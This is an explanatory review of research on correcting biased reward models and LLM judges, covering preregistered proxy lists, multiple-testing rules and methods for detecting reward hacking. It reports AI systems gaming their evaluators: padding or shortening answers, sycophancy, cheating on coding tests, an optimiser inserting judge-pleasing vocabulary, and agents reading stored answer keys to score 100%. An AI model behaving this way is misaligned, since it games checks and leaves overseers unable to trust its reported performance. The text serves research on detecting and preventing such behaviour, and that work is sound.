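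The plan also specifies the gold measure, the starting policies, the training prompts and the strength of optimisation. For best-of-*n*, this strength is *n*. For GRPO, it includes the KL penalty, the learning rate and the number of steps. The plan must also fix the sample size. If people truly prefer one policy's answers 60% of the time, about 194 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. The number of training runs matters too, because 10,000 answers from a single run can't show how much another run would differ. Finally, the plan needs rules for drawing a conclusion from the results and for handling failed runs and unreadable ratings.

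Lamparth and colleagues recommend that researchers measure true quality and the untargeted proxies on policy outputs, using best-of-*n* or a short training run, and track at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Researchers should also test at least two starting policies of different origin, because the same correction can help one and harm another. They should report the standard deviation of the judge's scores on a fixed set of answers before and after the correction, because a correction that shrinks the scores weakens optimisation under a KL penalty. The measure of true quality should not share its standard with the judge used in training, or it may reward the same tricks.

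Some of the rules help explain a bad result. If quality does not rise, researchers should repeat the experiment with only part of the correction, such as a quarter or half. If a partial correction beats the original judge, the full correction was too large. If no partial correction does, the feature probably carried information about quality. If neither quality nor any listed proxy changes, the KL divergence between the two policies shows whether the correction affected the policy at all.

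According to Lamparth and colleagues, even a perfect result supports only the claim of "no substitution within the measured panel". They ask authors to state the list of proxies but not to time-stamp it, so registering it in advance is an addition to their rules.

### False alarms and missed shifts

The simplest way to limit false alarms is to divide the 5% level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a p-value then has to be below 0.0025 to count as a change, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%. The Holm method gives the same guarantee and misses fewer real changes. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first one that is above its threshold. It works even when the features are correlated, as length and headings usually are.

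However, a stricter test also makes real drift easier to miss, which suits a developer who hopes to find none. Lamparth and colleagues therefore leave out the correction for multiple tests. They count a proxy as moved if its change is larger than random variation would plausibly produce, which at the 5% level means more than 1.96 standard errors. One such proxy is enough to rule out a clean success. This rule causes more false alarms. With 20 independent proxies that had not moved, it would wrongly rule out a clean success 64% of the time.

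The rule also makes small studies look cleaner. Suppose stated confidence rises by 4 points, with a standard error of 3. The limit is 5.9 points, so confidence counts as unmoved. With ten times as much data, the standard error would be about 0.95 and the limit 1.9 points, and the same rise would count as drift. (A small study does have more trouble showing that quality rose, so it does not get a clean success for free.)

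A tolerance in fixed units avoids this problem. The researchers decide beforehand how large a change would matter, say 2 points of confidence, and count the feature as unchanged only if the confidence interval for its change lies entirely within 2 points of zero. A small study will then usually be inconclusive instead of reassuring.

Researchers can claim that none of the listed features shifted without correcting for multiple tests, because every test has to pass and adding features makes the claim harder to reach by chance. They need the Holm correction only to say which features shifted.

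### A specimen with invented numbers

Imagine that researchers correct a reward model for length and train policies with GRPO against the original and corrected scores. All the numbers in this example are invented. The average answer falls from 310 to 240 words, as intended. The registered list has seven other proxies, and for each one the researchers calculate

$$z = \frac{|\text{change}| - \text{tolerance}}{\text{standard error}}$$

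A proxy counts as still if *z* is −1.64 or lower, which means its change is clearly smaller than the tolerance. It counts as moved if *z* is high enough to remain significant after the Holm correction for the seven tests. Any other result is unresolved.

| Proxy | Expected | Tolerance | Change | Standard error | *z* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (0 to 100) | Up | 2 | +5.0 | 0.8 | 3.75 | Moved |
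| Hedging phrases per 100 words | Down | 0.2 | −0.45 | 0.10 | 2.5 | Moved |
| Headings and bullet points per 100 words | Up | 0.5 | +0.88 | 0.20 | 1.9 | Unresolved |
| Agreement with users' false claims (%) | Up | 3 | +0.5 | 1.0 | −2.5 | Still |
| Citations per 100 words | Up | 0.2 | +0.02 | 0.05 | −3.6 | Still |
| Refusals of harmless requests (%) | Up | 1 | +0.2 | 0.3 | −2.7 | Still |
| Emotional tone (rated 1 to 5) | None | 0.2 | −0.05 | 0.05 | −3.0 | Still |

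The p-values for the first three rows are 0.0001, 0.006 and 0.029. The Holm method compares them with 0.05/7, 0.05/6 and 0.05/5, or about 0.007, 0.008 and 0.010. Confidence and hedging are significant by this method, but headings are not, although their p-value would have been significant if it had been the only one tested.

The gold measure, accuracy on open-ended factual questions with an answer key, falls by 3 points (95% confidence interval, 1 to 5 points). The verdict is bias substitution because two proxies changed and accuracy did not rise. If accuracy had clearly risen with the same proxy results, the verdict would have been contaminated success. If neither confidence nor hedging had changed, the verdict would have depended on the headings, and the researchers would have needed more data to choose between substitution and overcorrection.

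Without a registered list, the developer could have reported only that answers got shorter and that four proxies did not change. The developer could also have switched the gold measure to multiple-choice questions, which did not detect the harm in Lamparth and colleagues' length-penalty experiment.

Small details of the plan can change a result. A shorter answer usually contains fewer hedging phrases even if its tone is the same, so the list counts them per 100 words. Confidence and hedging reflect largely the same shift, so they should not count as independent evidence. If the researchers add a second starting policy and treat all 14 tests as one family, the first two Holm limits fall to about 0.0036 and 0.0038. Hedging would then no longer count as moved, though confidence would still decide the verdict. The plan therefore has to state which tests form a family.

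### Gates that stopped three models

Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, used registered limits in this way while training a small Qwen3 model to write Chinese essays that sound less machine-made. An LLM judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, compared each pair of essays in both orders. Qian used the pairs with consistent verdicts to train the model with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely without a separate reward model. Each new model had to meet the registered limits on length and style before Qian compared its essays with those of the starting model.

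The first version, trained on 89 pairs, beat the starting model in 83% of comparisons, counting ties as half. The second was trained on 240 pairs, and its median essay shrank to 75 characters, although the prompts specified about 300. The judge had preferred the shorter essay in 68% of the pairs with consistent verdicts, and the model had learned to write less. The length gate rejected the second version before any human evaluation.

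Qian then tried to remove the bias from the data by keeping only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 30 characters. The third version still wrote too little and failed the gate. Qian's explanation is that colloquial writing tends to be brief, so a model that learns the preferred style also learns to write less.

For the fourth version, Qian added a term to the training rule that rewards the model for reproducing the preferred essays. This made the essays longer but undid the improvement in style, so the model failed the style gate. Someone who had registered only a length gate might well have accepted it. The fifth version gave the extra term a third of the weight, passed both gates and beat the starting model in 77% of comparisons.

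The study has no independent gold measure. The win rates come from the same judge model that labelled the training pairs, and Qian's earlier rounds with a human rater had only 24 and 16 pairs, too few to detect preferences below about 85%. Qian also reports conflicting median lengths, 213 and 156 characters for the fifth version and 170 and 121 for the third. By the lower figure, the accepted model writes about half the length the prompts asked for. The main text does not state the limits of the length gate, so readers cannot check the decision to accept it. The second version's length is consistently given as 75 characters, which would fail any sensible length gate.

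### A registered prediction that failed

Naboulsi's study of fabricated citations has a much fuller registration. Language models often invent sources, possibly because training rewards answers that look well supported. Before querying any model, Naboulsi registered the hypotheses, statistical models, exclusion rules and correction for multiple tests in the Open Science Framework (OSF) public registry. The plan also included the title to use for a null result. Naboulsi also froze the 900 questions and published a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file.

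The study compared twelve versions of open models, from base models to fully trained assistants. Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply for questions about obscure but real sources, which a model is unlikely to remember. On those questions, the share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final versions, but it rose about as steeply for well-known sources. The odds ratio for the difference in slope was 1.09 per training stage (confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21, Holm-adjusted p = 0.36). The design had only a 73% chance of detecting the effect Naboulsi had planned for. Adding three models raised this to 83%, and the odds ratio became 0.93, slightly against the prediction.

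Naboulsi reports a null result. Without the registration, an author could easily have presented the rise from 5% to 57% as a confirmed prediction.

The share of trained models' answers with a fabricated citation also rose as predicted, from 34% to 74%, when the prompt asked for citations. Longer answers have more room for citations, so the plan included a control prompt that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. The citation prompt produced 28 points more fabrication than the control, far above the 5-point minimum Naboulsi had set.

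Naboulsi reports several deviations from the plan. The main analysis used only 12 of the 23 registered models, one experiment used a model with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, and a planned way of calculating confidence intervals required too much computation. One registered rule mistakenly accepted every citation that a database search had marked as real, but a hand check found that only 12 of 20 such citations were. Naboulsi had 6,852 of them checked again and reported the results under both rules. The difference between the citation prompt and the control was 13 points under the original rule and 28 points under the corrected one. The conclusion is the same either way, but readers can see how much the size of the difference depends on a change made after registration.

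A registered control can also be too weak. Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, and it preferred answers from trained models to answers from base models in 86% of pairs. To check whether the model was only counting citations, Naboulsi followed the registered plan and compared answers whose counts differed by at most one. The model still preferred the trained models' answers in 79% of pairs. But base models rarely cite anything, so many of these pairs had one citation in one answer and none in the other. In a later analysis of answers with exactly equal counts, which Naboulsi labels as unregistered, the figure fell to 52%, and nearly all the pairs were ties. The simple model had mostly rewarded the number of citations. A small pilot could have revealed the problem before the plan was final.

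### How close published experiments come

No published study appears to combine a debiased judge, optimisation against it and a registered list of other proxies. The nearest ones each lack something:

| Study | Correction | Optimisation | Fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and colleagues, length penalty | Penalty subtracted from the reward | GRPO | No registered list |
| Qian | Changes to the training pairs and training rule, not to the judge | DPO | Length and style gates, with no outside registry named |
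| Lyu and colleagues | Rule that rejects one kind of answer | GRPO | Prediction of the next flaw exploited |
| Naboulsi | None | None | Full plan on OSF |

Lamparth and colleagues ran the closest experiment. They changed the reward, trained policies, and measured confidence and sycophancy as well as length. They had good reasons for choosing these features, but readers have to trust that the list did not change after the results came in. Qian makes the closest use of registered limits. In the fourth version, a fix aimed at length made the model lose its style, and a check set in advance detected the loss.

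### Registering before the model exists

A time stamp proves that a plan existed on a certain date, but the researchers may already have seen the results by then. Anyone can download a public reward model and starting policy, run the experiment privately, and then register a list that fits what they found. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes using a model that nobody can have tested before registration. Researchers develop their method on current models, register it with rules for which future models qualify, and run the final analysis on the first qualifying model released afterwards.

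The team tested this on p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. They ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on models from four companies, using two tasks where they knew no effect existed. In the first task, each model compared a person's food diaries from two consecutive days. The later day was lower in calories about half the time, and the team counted a combination as a successful hack if the model chose the later day in at least 53% of about 100 pairs. In 32 of 44 cases (73%), the same combination fell short of that threshold on the next model. In the second task, detecting AI-written text among reviews from 2020, 17 of 23 hacks failed on the next model. The team also registered its own experiment in March 2026, and 6 of 7 hacks failed on the first qualifying model released afterwards.

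The diary result is weak evidence that different models have different biases. A model that guessed would choose the later day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time, so a result due to luck would fail to repeat in about 69% of cases, close to the 73% observed. Committing to a method in advance still helps, because researchers then cannot search the new model for another lucky combination.

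To test a bias correction this way, researchers would register the correction, the proxy list and the training recipe, then apply them to the next suitable judge or starting policy. Thomas and colleagues calculate a median wait of about ten days for a model from one of the four companies. The wait for a starting policy could be longer, because researchers need weights they can train. The plan also needs a rule for rejecting unsuitable models. Thomas and colleagues discarded a model if more than half its outputs were invalid, and they suggest adding a price limit or a minimum benchmark score. Such rules have to be precise enough for an outsider to apply, or the researchers could skip a model that gave an unwelcome result.

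An outside registry also makes it harder for a researcher to register ten lists privately and later show only the one that gave the best result. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted, a registration site, flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and that OSF makes registrations public after an embargo. A file in the researcher's own repository has neither protection, and its owner can alter the recorded dates. Han and Kim's version-controlled protocol and the registration documents that Qian released alongside the results are still better than no plan, since readers can compare them with what the researchers did. But readers have to trust the researchers about when they wrote the plan and whether they wrote others.

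### Checking the measuring instrument first

An LLM would have to rate many of the proxies on a list, and its ratings can change even when the answers do not. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, planned to study how models judge partly finished solutions to arithmetic problems. They first registered stability requirements for the judges, but both of their attempts failed to meet them. In the first, repeated rankings of the same candidates within one session had a median rank correlation of 0.40, against a required 0.90. In the second, responses to identical requests sent the next day agreed at 0.78, against a required 0.99. Ordinary technical checks found nothing wrong, because the requests had arrived correctly and the responses had the right format.

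Part of the cause is probably that shared servers process requests from different users in batches, which can slightly change the calculations. Many of the candidates were almost tied, so a tiny change was enough to reorder them. Waiting a day made little difference: identical requests agreed at 0.805 on the same day and 0.800 across days. Four providers had median agreement between 0.74 and 0.88. Running the model on a private server with software designed to avoid batch effects helped while the server was quiet, but disagreement rose 8.4-fold under heavy load.

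This was close to a worst case, because the judge had to rank nearly identical candidates in exact order. An average rating over thousands of answers should be much more stable. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot of about 1,000 requests, roughly 2% of the total, would have shown that both requirements were unattainable. They recommend measuring the noise and the typical differences between candidates, then simulating how often a sound instrument would pass, before setting the threshold.

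Researchers using a proxy list need to rate the same answers several times before setting a tolerance. If the average rating for emotional tone varies by 0.15 points between sessions on unchanged answers, a tolerance of 0.1 will produce false alarms. If the researchers raise the tolerance to 0.3, they should say that the test cannot detect smaller shifts.

Slow drift is more dangerous than random noise because collecting more ratings does not average it out. In Naboulsi's study, the judge called 37% of citations fabricated in the first part of the run, 49% in the second and 50% in the third, although the mix of citations barely changed. If the judge had rated the original policy's answers in the first part and the debiased policy's in the second, the drift alone could have looked like a 12-point rise in fabrication. Researchers can guard against this by shuffling both policies' answers together,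 hiding which policy wrote each one and having the judge re-rate a fixed set of answers at intervals.

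## How are proxies found that nobody listed?

Checking a registered list of features can show that none of them shifted, but it can't rule out shifts in features that aren't on the list. Lamparth and colleagues define every outcome of a correction over a finite list, so the same experiment can count as a clean success with one list and a contaminated success with a longer one. Suppose a length correction improves quality and leaves confidence, flattery and headings unchanged, but the policy starts repeating the user's question at the top of each answer. The experiment would still count as a clean success unless the list included that repetition.

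Averages can hide a shift even in a listed feature. If 10% of answers become 15 points more confident and the rest stay the same, the average rises by only 1.5 points, within the 2-point tolerance in the earlier invented example. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which exploitation spread through a share of the answers instead of changing every answer a little. That share grew to 26% for sycophancy, 40% for length and 42% for cheating on coding tests. Researchers can guard against this by also registering the share of answers above some threshold, but they still have to know which feature to measure.

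### Changing the form and keeping the content

If a judge gives an answer a high score for its substance, the score should survive a change of format. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, turn this idea into a test. They rewrite each answer five times with different formatting and the same content, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points. They also make five versions that keep the formatting but paraphrase the text or cut it to its key points. The test compares the two average drops in score:

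$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{format}}}{\Delta_{\text{format}} + \Delta_{\text{content}}}$$

If an answer scores 8.2 and its reformatted versions average 7.3, the drop is 0.9. If its reworded versions average 7.9, that drop is 0.3, and *G* is 0.75. The test flags answers with *G* above 0.6.

But a paraphrase keeps the meaning, so a fair judge may give it the same score as the original. The content drop is then close to zero, and even a tiny format drop pushes *G* towards 1. A reworded version can also score higher than the original, which makes the content drop negative. In one of the paper's examples, the format drop is 0.31 and the content drop is −0.12, which gives a *G* of 1.63, although the paper says *G* lies between 0 and 1.

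Akter and colleagues combined the stress test with two other detectors. One tracks whether the judge's scores still correlate with human scores, and the other looks for correct answers reached by invalid reasoning. They trained Llama 3 models from 2024 against two fixed judges on four language tasks, and three people labelled 1,200 pairs of answers. The paper's headline results are for summaries judged by GPT-4, with 74.2% precision (the share of flagged answers that people also considered exploitative) and 78.6% recall (the share of exploitative answers that the system flagged). Other tables in the paper give overall figures of 71.7% precision and 75.2% recall. Without the stress test, the remaining detectors reached 68.1% precision and 70.8% recall.

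The share of flags that are false depends on how common exploitation is. People found exploitation in about 17% of answers, and the system wrongly flagged 6.2% of the honest ones, so 1,000 answers would produce about 134 correct flags and 51 false ones. If only 2% of answers were exploitative, the same system would produce about 16 correct flags and 61 false ones. Each false flag wastes a reader's time or, if the system automatically lowers the scores of flagged answers, penalises good work. Stricter checks that the rewriting preserved the meaning cut the false alarm rate to 3.1%, but recall fell to 71.3%. Looser checks raised the false alarm rate to 14.8% and recall to 82.1%.

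The stress test works without anyone specifying which formatting feature the judge favors. It also worked almost as well with kinds of rewriting that weren't used to develop it, such as reordering sentences. But it misses most shortcuts that remain when an answer's form changes. On its own, it caught 76% of format-based exploitation, 18% of invented citations, 14% of confident false claims and 12% of sycophantic answers. The correlation tracker caught 67% to 71% of the last three kinds. Akter and colleagues describe monitoring as needing no further human labels after calibration, but calculating a correlation with human scores on new answers requires new human scores.

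### Letting a model propose the features

A language model can also suggest features for researchers to test. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) started with seven known biases and had a large model rewrite worse answers to include them. The large model then read the judge's mistakes and the judge's explanations of them, and proposed new biases, such as a preference for unusual information. The researchers looked for candidates in one dataset and tested them on another that had an answer key. They accepted between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven small judges.

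Testing candidates on separate data was sensible, but the test was easy to pass. Any candidate that raised the judge's error rate passed, and a rewrite with no real effect would do that nearly half the time by chance. The reported average increases in error, 4.5 to 10.8 points, are probably somewhat too large, because they were measured on the same questions used to choose which candidates passed.

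*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) trained a model to explain why a reward model scores one answer above another. The explainer proposes behaviours that are stronger in the higher-scoring answer. A second model then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the behaviour matters, adding it should raise the score and removing it should lower it. The researchers used DPO to train the explainer to prefer explanations that passed both checks. For one reward model, this raised the share that passed from 32% to 48%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o, so about half of the trained explainer's explanations were still unconfirmed.

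From 50 pairs of answers scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, the method produced six suspected biases:

- padding
- polished, formal wording
- repeating the user's own context
- adding related topics nobody asked about
- assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

Several of these were already well known, and the explainer's training data included examples of known reward hacking. The last one may not be a bias, since a well-founded error range improves an answer. GPT-5.5 helped decide which behaviours were unrelated to quality.

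He and colleagues then added these behaviours to rejected answers and retrained the reward model on the new pairs. Its accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, but training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%. The gap was larger on JudgeBiasBench, where accuracy rose from 69.0% to 74.5% with the targeted data and to 70.1% with ordinary data. For a stronger reward model, the targeted data's advantage was less than half a point on both benchmarks. Like Zhou and colleagues, they added the suspect behaviours only to rejected answers, so the reward model may have learned to penalise them everywhere. They did not train a policy on the new scores.

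*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes a way to find proxies without proposing them first. A reward model scores every token in the vocabulary (each word or part of a word) as a reply to a prompt, and researchers then examine the highest and lowest scores. The favoured tokens differed systematically between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma. The search covers every one-token reply, but it misses padding and self-praise, which appear only in longer replies.

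### Looking inside the reward model

Researchers with access to a reward model's weights can examine how it computes a score. The final score is a weighted sum of the last activations, *r* = *w*·*h* + *b*, and each layer adds a part of *h*. The score therefore splits exactly into contributions from the layers' components. However, the component with the largest contribution is not necessarily responsible for the preference.

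In *reward-lens*, a software library for such analyses, Nadaf (2026) checked whether these contributions identify causes by swapping each component's activations between the better and the worse answer and measuring how far the score moved. If they did, ranking components by contribution and by the effect of swapping would give similar results. The average rank correlation was −0.26 for one reward model and −0.03 for another. In one comparison, the last layers contributed most to the score, but swapping the first layers changed it most. The check used only three pairs of answers per model, enough to show that contributions can mislead but not how often. The library also has ready-made probes for length, confidence and other biases, but these test named features and use one to three pairs each.

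A sparse autoencoder is better suited to finding unnamed features. It is a network that learns to express activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The score then becomes approximately

$$r \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + \text{constant}$$

where *fᵢ* is how strongly feature *i* is active and *dᵢ* is its direction. A feature with a large *w*·*dᵢ* adds many points whenever it appears, so it is worth investigating. People still have to read the answers that activate it and work out what it represents. Nadaf's library includes this tool, but Nadaf has not yet run the experiment. *IR³* (2026) applies the same decomposition to a reconstructed reward function and turns it into a scorecard for people to inspect.

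Beigi and colleagues use activations to detect exploitation directly. They train one model, the hacker, to earn high scores from a fixed reward model, and a classifier, the auditor, to recognise the hacker's exploits from the reward model's activations. To choose training examples for the auditor, they start with a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. The difference between their activations gives a direction associated with real improvement. The suspicion score for a hacker's answer is

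$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

The method computes a suspicion score from two quantities, *G* and *C*, without naming a feature at any step. *G* is how far the hacker's answer outscores the preferred one, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. *C* is the cosine similarity between the improvement direction and the hacker's own change from the rejected answer. If the rejected, preferred and hacker's answers score 2, 4 and 7, *G* is 1.5. The suspicion score is then 1.2 if *C* is 0.2, and 0.15 if *C* is 0.9.

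The researchers then froze the auditor and used it to lower the reward for suspicious answers while training a new policy. Summaries from Llama 3.1 8B (2024) averaged 341 tokens after ordinary training and 157 after training with the auditor, and their overlap with reference summaries rose slightly. The auditor reportedly misclassified 4% to 7% of genuine answers and 5% to 9% of exploits. Error rates that low imply an average AUC of at least 0.88, but the AUC in the paper's main detection test is 0.82, so the error rates probably come from easier examples.

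An auditor may not recognise a new kind of exploit. An auditor trained on sycophancy detected length exploits, and vice versa, with an AUC of about 0.76. When the training or test exploit was cheating on code, the AUC for the unfamiliar exploit was only 0.55 to 0.62, where guessing would give 0.5. Once the auditor helps set the reward, a policy can also learn to evade it, so the auditor is no longer an independent check. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) applies a similar classifier to the policy's own activations to detect hacking while the policy is still writing. That classifier also learns from known examples of hacking.

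### A proxy found only afterwards

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports a shortcut that would have been hard to list in advance. A language model reviewed contract clauses, deciding whether each one broke a policy and explaining why. An LLM judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's. Another language model, the optimiser, repeatedly rewrote the reviewing model's prompt to improve its results.

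The optimiser learned which terms the judge favoured and added an instruction to wrap every explanation in a fixed preamble full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the reviewing model became no more precise at finding faulty clauses. Measuring precision separately exposed the shortcut, much as Zhou's hidden answer key exposed inflated pass rates in self-play. The pass rates are rough, because Wahi's test sets of this kind had at most 19 cases each. They also apparently cover different cases, since no single number of cases up to 19 can produce both percentages.

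Wahi also describes a way to detect cheating without knowing its form. On a set of 47 contract cases, agents scored 100% by reading stored answer keys, but 68.1% when they had no access to files. One badly written case exposed the cheating, because its key required treating an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. Wahi now plants such impossible cases deliberately and investigates any perfect score. This method detects leaked answers, but it would not have detected the favoured vocabulary.

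### What each method needs

| Method | Gold labels | Access to internals | Work for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress test (Akter and colleagues) | To set the threshold and track correlation | No | Label answers and check doubtful rewrites |
| Proposed biases (Lai and colleagues) | Answer key | No | Check that each proposal makes sense |
| Learned explanations (He and colleagues) | For retraining only | No, only scores | Decide which behaviours are biases |
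| Sparse autoencoder (Nadaf) | None | Yes | Name the features |
| Auditor (Beigi and colleagues) | Preference labels and task results | Yes | Read flagged answers to identify the shortcut |
| Separate outcome measure (Wahi) | Human labels for the outcome | No | Work out why the two measures diverged |

Developers who use a commercial judge through an API usually cannot see its activations, so they cannot use the autoencoder or the auditor. Methods that need no gold labels can reveal what a judge rewards, but they can't show that rewarding it is a mistake.

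### Testing a discovery on a fresh run

A newly found proxy is a hypothesis, because a wide search will turn up some features that changed only by chance. Testing those features again on the same answers will give the same results, so researchers need to register the proxy and then test it on a fresh run.

A fresh run means training again with a new random seed and new prompts. Holding back half the answers from the first run is not enough, because they all come from the same policy, and patterns in its answers may have arisen by chance in that run.

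A judge's agreement with reference scores can be much lower on new material than on the examples used to tune its prompt. In Wahi's attempt to improve a judge of code quality, exact agreement was 80% on the 15 code directories used for tuning, but 51.9% on the full set of 54. If the full set includes the original 15 and their results did not change, agreement on the other 39 was only about 41%. People had scored the 15 directories and a model had scored the rest, which may explain part of the drop.

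To test the favoured-vocabulary shortcut, researchers would register the list of terms and use precision at finding faulty clauses as the gold measure. They would then rerun the optimiser on new clauses, once with the original judge and once with a corrected one. They would also remove the preamble from some of the new explanations and rescore them to see whether the preamble still raises the judge's scores.

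Another run may lead to a different shortcut, so the first result could be real even if the vocabulary does not reappear. The researchers should repeat the open-ended search on the new answers.
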